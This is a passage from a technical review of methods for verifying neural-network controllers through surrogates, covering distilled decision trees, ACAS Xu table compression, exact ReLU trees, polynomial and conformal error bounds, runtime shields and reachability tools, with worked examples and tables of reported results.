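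The error per pair may be much smaller. The figure of 0.08 comes from a test in which Farooq and Iqbal halved the number of recorded runs, and the collision probability that shifted by 0.08 points seems to have been the whole team's. If so, the shift doesn't need to be multiplied by 21. But the error could be larger than the shift observed in one test, so the calculation doesn't establish a worst case with or without the multiplication. Elsewhere, they openly describe what they verify as a probabilistic abstraction, and they claim no provably conservative bounds.

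### What the tree adds to a simulation

The evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide comes from simulating the networks. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes put the collision rate below roughly 0.3% at the usual confidence level, for random starting positions. This bound applies directly to the networks and doesn't depend on the distilled trees. The model of the trees gives a similar figure for the same starting positions, but using it to draw a conclusion about the networks takes 52 minutes of checking and an additional assumption.

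The best reply is that a solver can find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million episodes will probably not appear in a simulation of 10,000. If a solver finds one in the surrogate, engineers can start the network from the same state and see whether it fails too. In the simplified game of Pong, this check showed that the network did not share the tree's failure. One run is enough to check a failure this way, but not to confirm that the network never fails. Searching the surrogate also misses failures that only the network has, like the one in the corridor.

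Farooq and Iqbal make little use of this advantage in their PRISM model of the drones, since they report average probabilities over random starting positions. Listing the starting positions with the highest risk of collision, and simulating the networks from each one, would have added information that random sampling can't easily provide.

A surrogate can also help when it is dangerous to put the network in control. The bound holds for disagreements counted along the surrogate's path, so engineers could let a verified tree drive and only record what the network would have done. If the network disagreed at least once in 0.5% of the episodes, its failure rate would be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the tree's. But the method needs a surrogate that agrees with the network throughout almost every episode, and the drones' trees are far from that.

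### When the network is itself the copy

In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a neural network is the surrogate and a table is the original. Every second, the system either reports that there is no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers built the table by calculating the advice in advance for a grid of possible encounters. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million states and a score for each of the five options in every state, which takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

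Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores. It gave different advice from the table in 2.02% of states, while decision trees of up to 100 megabytes did so in over 6%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. Because the network was slow, they replaced it with 45 small ones, which had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. On average, the copy was as safe as the original, but Julian and colleagues add that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

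An average agreement rate can hide where the disagreements are. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 small networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks gave the same advice in 92% to 99% of states where the table reports no conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. Part of this gap may come from a difference in table versions. The five tables have about 90 million states each. Together, they have nearly four times as many states as the table that Julian and colleagues describe, whose large network reproduced 90% to 94% of the turns.

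Boniol and colleagues also converted the tables, without loss, into a form that a program can check exhaustively. They tested ten properties that earlier researchers had formulated for the networks and verified on a few of them with Reluplex. Four of the ten fail for at least one table, each with a concrete encounter as a counterexample. So a proof about a network can be correct while the table it copies violates the property. Here too, the versions may differ, and the earlier proofs didn't cover all 45 networks.

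Most proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern single decisions, for example that the system advises a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their algorithm starts from all possible collisions and works backwards one second at a time, looking for earlier states from which the networks' advice leads to a collision. It rounds each state before passing it to a network, to keep the number of states finite.

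The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, the aircraft also collided under the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the advice turned it back. For comparison, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, only about one batch in fourteen contained a collision.

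The rounded system is another surrogate, and again only its failures carry over to the original networks. Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collisions when aircraft fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they point out that such a proof doesn't show that the original networks are safe.

Bak and Tran didn't run their search on the original tables, so we don't know whether compression caused the collisions they found. In one collision, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear, and an exact copy of the table might do no better. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the networks' input is the cause.

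## Methods that carry a guarantee over to the network

The drones' trees agreed with their networks at a high rate, but not closely enough for a proof about the trees to carry over to the networks. Some methods prove a stronger link between surrogate and network. They prove that the two choose the same action in every state, that their actions differ by at most a known amount in every state, or that their behaviour stays close from most randomly chosen starting states. So far, researchers have achieved the stronger links only on the smaller systems.

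### Exact trees

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Across states where the same neurons have positive sums, the network's outputs are linear functions of the state. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use this to turn a network with discrete actions into a tree that chooses the same action as the network in every state. Their algorithm works from the network's weights and needs no recorded episodes.

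The paper illustrates its algorithm with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three actions. The hidden neuron outputs z = max(x₁, 0), and the three actions get the scores 0.001, 0 and z. The network takes the action with the highest score and breaks ties by taking the first. The algorithm starts with all possible states at the top node and applies three rules.

1. If a hidden neuron is on for some of the states that reach a node and off for others, split the node where the neuron switches.
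2. If every neuron is settled but two different actions can still win, split the node where their scores are equal.
3. If only one action can win, make the node a leaf with that action.

Rule 1 splits the top node at x₁ = 0. On the left the neuron is off, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, and action 1 always wins. On the right the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁, so action 1 or action 3 can win, and rule 2 splits the node at x₁ = 0.001:

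```
if x1 <= 0:
    take action 1
otherwise, if x1 <= 0.001:
    take action 1
otherwise:
    take action 3
```

A single test at 0.001 would produce the same actions. The tree has an extra test because it follows the network's internal switches.

Splitting on every neuron in every branch would quickly become impossible. The standard cart-pole network described at the start, with two layers of 64 neurons, has 2¹²⁸ combinations of neurons that are on or off. Most of these can't occur, and the algorithm avoids them by solving a small optimisation problem before each split to check that some state can reach both sides. For a network with m inputs, A actions and $n_l$ neurons in hidden layer l, the proof by Chang and colleagues gives at most

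$$2^{A-1}\prod_{l}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{n_l}{k}$$

leaves. The sum is the largest number of pieces into which $n_l$ flat cuts can divide an m-dimensional space. With two inputs, for instance, three lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces.

Chang and colleagues describe this growth as polynomial in the width of the layers, which is correct if the numbers of inputs, layers and actions stay fixed. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. The limit is 53,138 leaves for a cart-pole network with two hidden layers of eight neurons, and about 920 billion for the standard network with two layers of 64. Actual trees can be much smaller than the limit, and the algorithm converted every network in the experiments in under a minute.

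To verify the mountain-car controllers, Chang and colleagues checked whether the car reaches the hilltop within a given time from every starting point in a small interval. They first encoded the whole run as one formula for the solver. For a network with a single hidden neuron, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) once the run exceeded 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it handled 64 steps. In cart-pole, it could not handle more than ten steps with any controller.

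The solver then advances one or two steps at a time, and all the states the system could reach are enclosed in a rectangle before it continues. The rectangle includes some states that never occur, so the method can fail to prove a true property but can't prove a false one. It covered 200 steps of mountain car and 25 of cart-pole. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network in mountain car, and up to twice as fast in cart-pole. The tree is faster because its formula contains only conditions on the state, while the network's formula also has a variable for each neuron.

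Because the tree and the network are equal, these proofs also hold for the network, which can stay in use while the solver works on the tree. The equality theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could still make the two produce different actions very close to a threshold. A more serious limit is that the proofs cover only 25 steps, a twentieth of a full cart-pole episode.

An exact tree also meets the condition for showing the network's reasons, because changing one input has the same effect on both. It makes the network easier for a solver to check, but not much easier for a person to read. Chang and colleagues call their trees soft, although each decision follows a single path through oblique tests, whose weights come from multiplying the network's weights through its layers. In the plots for mountain car, the regions of constant action become more intricate as the network gets deeper.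 Chang and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the trees, and the larger ones are presumably as hard to follow as other large trees.

Later work uses exact descriptions that look even less like a readable policy. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes a ReLU network exactly as a hybrid zonotope, a set defined by linear equations in continuous and two-valued variables. It uses this description to calculate exactly which states would lead the system, under the network's control, into a given set in one step. The method requires a linear model of the system.

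### Error bounds that hold in every state

When actions are continuous, a surrogate's action can differ slightly from the network's. If that difference has a proven limit, one can calculate how far it can push the system off course.

Suppose x is a cart's distance from its target, and each action u moves the cart by u, so the next position is x + u. The surrogate chooses u = −0.5x, which halves the distance at every step. Suppose also that someone has proved that the network's action differs from the surrogate's by at most 0.1 for every x between −1 and 1. Under the network, the position then follows

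$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+e_t,\qquad |e_t|\le 0.1.$$

If both policies start from the same place, the distance between their paths is at most 0.1 after one step. In the next step the dynamics halve that distance and the network can add another 0.1, which makes 0.15. The limit then grows to 0.175 and approaches

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.5}=0.2.$$

Within five steps, the surrogate brings the cart from any position between −1 and 1 to within 0.031 of the target. Under the network, the cart can end up at most 0.194 farther away, so it is guaranteed to be within 0.225. This proves that the network meets a requirement of 0.25, but leaves open whether it meets one of 0.2. The proof also depends on the cart staying in the region where the error bound holds. It does, because the network moves the cart from any position between −1 and 1 to within 0.6 of the target.

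This margin stays below 0.2 however long the episode lasts, because the system shrinks earlier errors at each step. The margin depends on the dynamics as much as on the surrogate. If the distance shrank by only a tenth per step, the same action error would require a margin of 1. If the system were unstable and the distance grew by a tenth per step, the margin would reach 5.7 after 20 steps and continue to grow.

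*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) automates this reasoning for systems with nonlinear equations of motion. It repeats the following steps each time the network chooses an action.

1. Enclose all the states the system could be in by now in a box.
2. Evaluate the network on a grid of points in the box, and construct a polynomial from the results.
3. Prove a limit on the difference between polynomial and network anywhere in the box.
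4. Calculate all the states the system could reach if the action were the polynomial's value plus or minus this limit.

For a network N with one input between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d is

$$P(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}N\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\binom{d}{k}x^k(1-x)^{d-k}.$$

The Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the network's outputs at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with most of the weight on points near x. It preserves how the action depends on the state. A simpler method that recorded only the range of possible actions would have to allow every action in that range in every state of the box, including combinations that the network never produces.

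For step 3, Huang and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. They divide the box into small cells and compare the polynomial with the network at the centre of each. Elsewhere in a cell, both functions can move away from their central values by at most L times the distance, which gives

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\max_{c}\,|P(c)-N(c)|\;+\;L\cdot(\text{diagonal of a cell}),$$

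where c runs over the centres. Although the calculation uses samples, the result is a proof, since the second term covers all the points in between.

The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. With L = 10 and a box 0.1 wide in every direction, reducing the second term to 0.001 takes about 2 million samples for two state variables and 16 trillion for four. The six test systems had two to four state variables.

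One test used a nonlinear system with two state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The simpler method's reachable set grew out of control within 25 steps. With an error limit of 0.015, the polynomial method proved in about ten minutes that the system reaches its target region after 35 steps. It failed for another network on the same task, even though the error limit was smaller, at 0.012. A small error limit therefore doesn't guarantee a proof, because the result also depends on how errors propagate through the closed loop.

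Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, use regression to fit polynomials to samples of the network's inputs and outputs, then calculate a rigorous bound on how far the polynomials can differ from the network. They test the method on systems with up to 17 state variables. It works only for ReLU networks, but it can be much faster than the method of Huang and colleagues where both apply. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, it took 41 seconds and theirs took 3,184.

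Huang and colleagues describe their polynomial as a form of knowledge distillation. It is an unusual surrogate because it covers only one small box of states for one step and is then replaced by another, so it gives no overview of the policy. A successor, *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), approximates the network neuron by neuron. Each neuron's activation function has only one input, so approximating it doesn't require a grid over all the state variables.

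More recent work also approximates the system's equations of motion. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*, enclose nonlinear equations between tight linear bounds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward calculation with a backward calculation of the states from which the system can reach a given set. This improves performance, but the paper still lists a weakness of the whole approach, which is that the computation required grows with the number of dimensions.

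### Statistical bounds for controllers that see images

A camera image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 values, far too many for a grid, and there is no usable equation for how each pixel changes when a cart moves. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) therefore distills an image-based controller into several small networks that receive the physical state, such as position and velocity. These surrogates have two layers of 20 neurons and are no more readable than other networks of that size, but existing tools can verify them.

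Training has two objectives, to imitate the original network's actions and to keep the surrogate's Lipschitz constant low, because a low constant makes the later calculations tighter. When the two objectives conflict, the algorithm improves the imitation as far as it can without raising the constant. Geng and colleagues then use *POLAR* to calculate all the states each surrogate can reach, and widen these sets to allow for the difference between the surrogate and the original network.

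They can't prove a limit on this difference for all possible images, so they estimate one by conformal prediction. Suppose one runs both controllers from 19 random starting states and records the largest distance between their paths each time. The distance from a twentieth start, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. Its chance of being the largest is therefore 1 in 20, so with a probability of at least 95% it won't exceed the maximum of the first 19. This holds for any distribution of distances, provided that all the starts are drawn independently from the same distribution.

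For k recorded distances and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the r-th smallest distance, where

$$r=\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Geng and colleagues use 60 runs in each region of starting states and α = 0.05, so r is 58 and the two largest distances don't count. If r exceeded k, there would be no finite bound.

Two ways of widening the surrogate's reachable sets have been tried. One computes the sets first, then adds the bound on the distance between the surrogate's paths and the original controller's. The other bounds the difference between the two controllers' actions and widens the range of actions at every step. If the widened sets still extend beyond the target region although the original controller succeeds in simulation, the algorithm trains new surrogates on smaller regions or with a lower Lipschitz constant.

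The tests checked whether a pendulum would be in a target region after 30 steps, a mountain car after 60 and a cart-pole system after 20. For comparison, Geng and colleagues also applied conformal prediction directly to the original controller. The table shows how much of the truly safe area each method verified. The researchers counted a small cell of starting states as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it succeeded.

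| Task | No surrogate | Several surrogates, path bound | Several surrogates, action bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The surrogates with the path bound verified between 7 and 25 percentage points more of the safe area than the direct method did. Of the cells classified as safe, 99.9% were truly safe for the pendulum, 97.9% for mountain car and nearly all for cart-pole. The action bound verified less, mainly because the extra range of actions enlarges the reachable set at every step. Noise in the relation between state and image also reduced the verified area. With the larger of two noise levels, the path bound verified only 52.7% of the safe area for the pendulum.

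### What "with high confidence" covers

Geng and colleagues state a theorem that, with probability at least 95%, the widened set contains every path the original controller can take from the region. The conformal bound supports only a weaker claim, that the path from *one randomly drawn start* stays within the widened set with probability at least 95%. Their proof infers the stronger claim from the weaker one without further argument, and that inference is invalid.

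Suppose the controller fails badly from 1% of the starting states in a region. The chance that at most two of 60 random starts fall in this 1% is about 98%. The bound excludes the two largest distances, so in those cases the failures don't affect it and the widened set doesn't cover them. Under the theorem, this should happen at most 5% of the time.

Combining regions is a further difficulty. For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues calculate separate bounds in 64 regions. Even if each bound had a 95% probability of holding for all starting states in its region, independently of the others, the probability that all 64 hold would be only about 4%. Yet their final theorem gives a 95% probability that everything declared safe is safe.

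The 95% is also an average over all possible samples. For about one in twenty samples of size 60, the bound covers fewer than 90% of the starts in its region. The high accuracy in the experiments is good evidence about these three controllers, but that evidence comes from checking the verdicts against simulations, not from the theorem.

A valid reading is still useful, because an engineer who draws a start at random from a region can expect the original controller to stay within the widened set at least 95% of the time. But a failure rate of up to 5% is far too high for a critical system. Lowering it to 0.1% would take at least 999 runs per region, or more than 600,000 for the 625 regions of the cart-pole task. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and they suggest that a solver might eventually prove a bound on the difference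 between the controllers.

### A surrogate for the safety margin of a car

A complete driving system has cameras, prediction, planning and control, and distilling all of it into a small policy would be difficult. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) instead build a surrogate for the outcome of a simulated drive. They describe a traffic scenario by parameters θ, such as the speed of the car in front, how hard it brakes, the initial distance and the weather. A small network f learns to predict from θ the safety margin ρ(θ), which is the smallest distance to other road users during the drive.

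They then compare f with the simulator in K randomly drawn scenarios and call the largest error λ. If

$$K\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\eta+1\Big),$$

then with confidence 1 − η the error exceeds λ in at most a share ε of all scenarios. Li and colleagues choose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires at least 1,582 scenarios. As a last step, a verification tool tries to prove that f(θ) − λ is at least 0.1 metres for every θ. If it succeeds, the car keeps this distance in at least 99% of randomly drawn scenarios, with 99.9% confidence.

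The 99% is the share of scenarios that are safe, and the 99.9% is the confidence that the random sample wasn't misleading. Geng and colleagues combine these two kinds of chance in a single figure of 95%. Neither method rules out rare failures, and both depend on the distribution from which the researchers draw their cases. If real traffic contains more hard braking than the simulated scenarios, the 99% doesn't apply to it.

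The tool proved safety in three of ten cases, one in which the car in front brakes suddenly and two in which the car follows a pedestrian. In the other sudden-braking case, the surrogate predicted a comfortable 5.5 metres at the failed check, but λ was 6.9, so the surrogate's inaccuracy made the proof fail. In most of the remaining cases, the surrogate itself predicted a collision.

Large errors also revealed a fault in which the car stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs in one kind of scenario and 26 of 3,000 in another. Li and colleagues removed these runs and trained the surrogates again, so any guarantee from the cleaned data excludes this fault. The effect on the reported results is probably small, because only the scenario with the single removed run passed verification. However, 26 runs in 3,000 is almost the entire 1% that the guarantee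 does not cover.

The main claim, 99% safety with 99.9% confidence, doesn't require the surrogate. It follows from elementary statistics if 688 randomly drawn scenarios all turn out safe. The surrogate is more useful when verification fails, because a solver can then search it for dangerous combinations of parameters. In a scenario where another car cuts in, the search showed that, according to the surrogate, larger distances are safe only if the other car is also fast enough.

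### Distilling the policy together with its environment

All the methods so far need the equations of motion or a simulator. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, instead learn a small model of the environment alongside the surrogate. An encoder network maps each real state to one of finitely many abstract states. The algorithm uses the original network's experience to learn the rewards and transition probabilities between abstract states, and distills a policy that takes only the abstract states as input. A model checker can then calculate the distilled policy's return or its probability of reaching an unsafe state in the abstract model.

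The remaining question is how far the model's figures are from reality. Let r be the largest error in the model's reward for one step, and let p be the largest error in the expected value of the next state that results from wrong transition probabilities. If D is the largest difference between the distilled policy's value in the model and in the real environment, then one step contributes at most r + γp, and whatever difference remains afterwards counts with the discount factor γ. So D is at most r + γp + γD, which gives

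$$D\le\frac{r+\gamma p}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the difference is at most 1.99, while the value itself can be up to 100 if rewards are up to 1 per step. Delgrange and colleagues average the errors over the states that the distilled policy visits, so their bound is on the average difference. They can estimate these average errors from samples, and the resulting bound holds with a stated confidence.

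Both values in this bound belong to the distilled policy, so the guarantee covers that policy's performance in the real environment. It extends to the original network only if someone separately bounds the difference between the two policies. The follow-up paper, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), trains the distilled policy to behave more like the original, but the formal guarantees still apply to the distilled one. The approach is therefore well suited to replacing a network, but much less suited to certifying one that will keep running the system.

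The table compares the five kinds of link. The last column describes the largest systems in the experiments.

| Link | What follows for the original network | Main assumptions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in every state (Chang and colleagues) | Every property proved for the tree | ReLU network, discrete actions, equations of motion | 4 state variables, 25 steps |
| Action error with a proven limit (*ReachNN*, Dutta and colleagues) | It stays within the widened reachable set | Continuous actions, equations of motion, a limit on how fast the network's output changes or ReLU neurons | 4 state variables for *ReachNN*, 17 for Dutta and colleagues |
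| Distance between paths, with a conformal bound (Geng and colleagues) | From a random start, it stays within the widened set with a probability of at least 95% | Independent random starts, equations of motion, recorded pairs of state and image | 64 × 64 images, 4 state variables, 20 steps |
| Error in the predicted safety margin, with a statistical bound (Li and colleagues) | At least 99% of random scenarios are safe, with 99.9% confidence | Independent random scenarios, realistic simulator | Complete driving system in simulation |
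| Difference in value between abstract model and environment (Delgrange and colleagues) | Nothing without a further bound, since the guarantee covers the distilled policy | Representative samples of the distilled policy's behaviour | Standard control tasks such as cart-pole |

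## Guarding the network with a verified surrogate, or verifying it directly

Engineers who can't prove that a surrogate behaves like its network can instead run the verified surrogate alongside the network and let it take over when the network's action might lead to danger, or they can verify the network itself.

### How a shield works

A shield is a verified component that overrides the network's action at run time when that action could lead to an unsafe state. It has to block more than the actions that lead directly into an unsafe state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision, so a shield has to intervene before the car reaches that point.

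In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) built such shields from distilled programs in four steps.

1. Fit a simple program to the network. The user chooses its form, such as a weighted sum of the state variables. The training states come from running the program, as in DAgger. A random search adjusts the weights to bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty whenever the program reaches an unsafe state.
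2. Look for an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program controls it.
3. If the solver finds no invariant, try again with a smaller range of starting states. Then fit further programs until their invariants together cover all the starting states.
4. At run time, predict the next state under the network's action. Apply that action if the predicted state lies in the invariant, and the program's action if it doesn't.

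For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against both the lean and the motion. With N for the network, S for the program, f for the model of the environment and I for the invariant, the shielded system takes the action

$$a(s)=\begin{cases}N(s) & \text{if } f(s,N(s))\in I,\\ S(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### A cart between two walls

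Suppose a cart at position x moves to x + u when the controller chooses the action u. The cart starts within 1 of the centre, and there are walls 2 away from the centre on either side. The program is u = −0.5x, which halves the cart's distance to the centre at each step.

To find an invariant, the solver searches for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. The states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant. For the cart, E(x) = x² − c works with any c from 1 to 4, because E is positive beyond the walls, where x² exceeds 4, and at most zero at the start, where x² is at most 1. One step of the program changes E by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is never positive.

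Suppose the solver chooses c = 1, so that the invariant runs from −1 to 1.

| Position | Network's action | Predicted position | Action applied | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | network's | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | network's | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | 1.2 | program's (−0.45) | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | +1.5 | 2.4 | program's (−0.45) | 0.45 |

The cart now stays between −1 and 1 for any number of steps. It starts in this range, the shield allows the network's action only if that action keeps the cart there, and otherwise the program's action keeps it there. This proof doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so it would hold even if the network acted at random. It proves that the network is safe with the shield, but not that the network is safe alone.

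Fidelity therefore affects how often the shield intervenes, but not whether the system is safe. A poor match can lead to more overrides and a lower return, but it doesn't always. For example, a network that moves the cart back and forth between 0 and 0.3 never chooses the same action as the program, yet the shield never overrides it.

The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If a gust of wind can shift the cart by up to 0.2 and the model leaves this out, the shield may accept a predicted position of 0.95 and the cart may end up at 1.15, outside the invariant. To allow for the gust, the shield must accept only predicted positions within 0.8 of the centre. The program still keeps the cart inside the invariant, since it brings the cart from 1 to 0.5 and the gust can add at most 0.2. Zhu and colleagues include such bounded disturbances in their proofs.

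### Overrides, slowdown and performance

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 control tasks with 2 to 18 state variables, running each for 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps. In seven tasks, the networks never failed and the shields never intervened. The table shows the other eight, where the shields prevented every failure. Its last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

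| Task | State variables | Failures without shield | Overrides in 5 million steps | Slowdown | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
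| Four cars in convoy | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight cars in convoy | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The slowdown, meaning the extra computing time for the shield, ranged from 2% to 21% across all 15 tasks. Even for the oscillator, the shield overrode only 1.9% of the network's decisions.

The shielded network settled faster than the program in every task, which is a good reason to guard a network rather than replace it with the program. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that shielding retains the network's performance. But they don't report how fast the network settles without a shield, so the experiments don't show how much the shield reduces return. For the oscillator, they acknowledge that the shield trades performance for safety.

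Some overrides were unnecessary. In the cart example, the push from 0.9 to 1.2 was harmless, because the program could have brought the cart back from there. A larger invariant, with c = 4, would have allowed it. For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the overrides prevented an unsafe decision, which leaves more than 24,000 that didn't. They blame the large penalty for unsafe states, which made the program more cautious and less like the network.

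Polynomials of higher degree can describe larger invariants, but they take longer to find and evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced overrides by only 4% and increased the slowdown from 7% to 27%. For the convoy of eight cars, degree 8 had produced no result after two hours. At degree 4, the setting of the main experiments, this comparison lists 40,542 overrides for the pendulum, while the main results list 65. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the comparison's absolute numbers are hard to interpret.

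Producing a new shield is also faster than training a new network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a previously trained network failed 77 times in 1,000 episodes. They produced a new shield in under ten minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The new shield prevented these failures with about nine overrides per episode.

These programs can be hard to read. The pendulum program has three short formulas, but the conditions for choosing among them are polynomials with up to 13 terms.

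### Verified policies that replace the network

Much of the recent work on verified symbolic policies removes the network altogether. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with a decision tree trained directly by reinforcement learning and alternates between verification and further training. The verifier encloses the starting states in a box, cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, calculates where each piece goes, and repeats this for every step. If a piece leaves the safe region, the algorithm traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes from the states it finds there. The tree itself is the controller, so the proof does not apply to any network.

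In 53 of 60 runs on a version of mountain car with continuous actions, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. The same procedure with ordinary starting states succeeded in 46 runs. In cart-pole, the average number of steps proven safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 10 in the VIPER paper. No tree reached the target of 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average return also fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the extra training episodes ended after 200 steps, while the return is measured over up to 500.

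König and colleagues also distilled 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and 20 failed in simulation from at least one starting state. One tree earned a nearly perfect return and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. An engineer who used such a tree as a shield because of its high return would have no safety guarantee.

König and colleagues mention other verifiers for tree policies, including one by Schilling and colleagues (2023) that works in continuous time and one by Jain and colleagues (2024) for groups of trees. These also verify the tree as the controller. Anderson and colleagues (2020) instead follow the shielding approach and alternate between training a network and a verifiable symbolic policy.

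### Calculating every state the network can reach

Reachability analysis tools can also verify a network without first fitting a surrogate policy. As in *ReachNN*, they enclose all the states the system could be in at each step. The network is safe for T steps if none of the enclosures through step T contains an unsafe state. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often had serious problems with enclosures that included states the system could not reach.

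*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the excess with an algorithm called CLIPPER. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, CLIPPER splits the range of a state variable or treats the "on" and "off" cases of a neuron separately. It then calculates tighter bounds for each part, processing many parts in parallel on a graphics card.

CLIPPER was compared with five other tools on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The required property is false in four of the tasks, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. On one of those six, a unicycle model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, an older tool took four and a half hours, and CORA took 13 seconds. None of the tools could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with four. The largest systems with a successful proof had six state variables.

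Network size is another limit. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical range of reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification intractable for motion planners with millions. Like a shield, its solution places a small verified controller between the large network and the machine. The safety proof relies on this controller, which follows the paths that the planner generates.

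Verification becomes easier if engineers choose a suitable kind of controller before training. Kresse and colleagues use one that rounds its inputs, which divides the state space into cells with one action each. If verification fails at some step, their method, ReachECO, looks for safe alternatives at that step or earlier ones and changes the actions in the affected cells. It repaired five controllers that keep a car at a distance from the one in front, and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proof is complete once a further step adds no new states to the reachable set. ReachECO also certified three controllers for a docking task from the same competition, though the conditions may have differed from those in CLIPPER's test. All these proofs apply to the repaired controller, not to an ordinary network that is already running.

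### Querying the network one state at a time

If the environment has finitely many states, a program can follow the network through every state it can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that does this. It starts in the initial state, looks up the network's action, and adds every state that can follow, together with its probability. It repeats this until there are no new states. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines the next state, because the network fixes the action in each one. A model checker can then calculate the exact probability of a failure.

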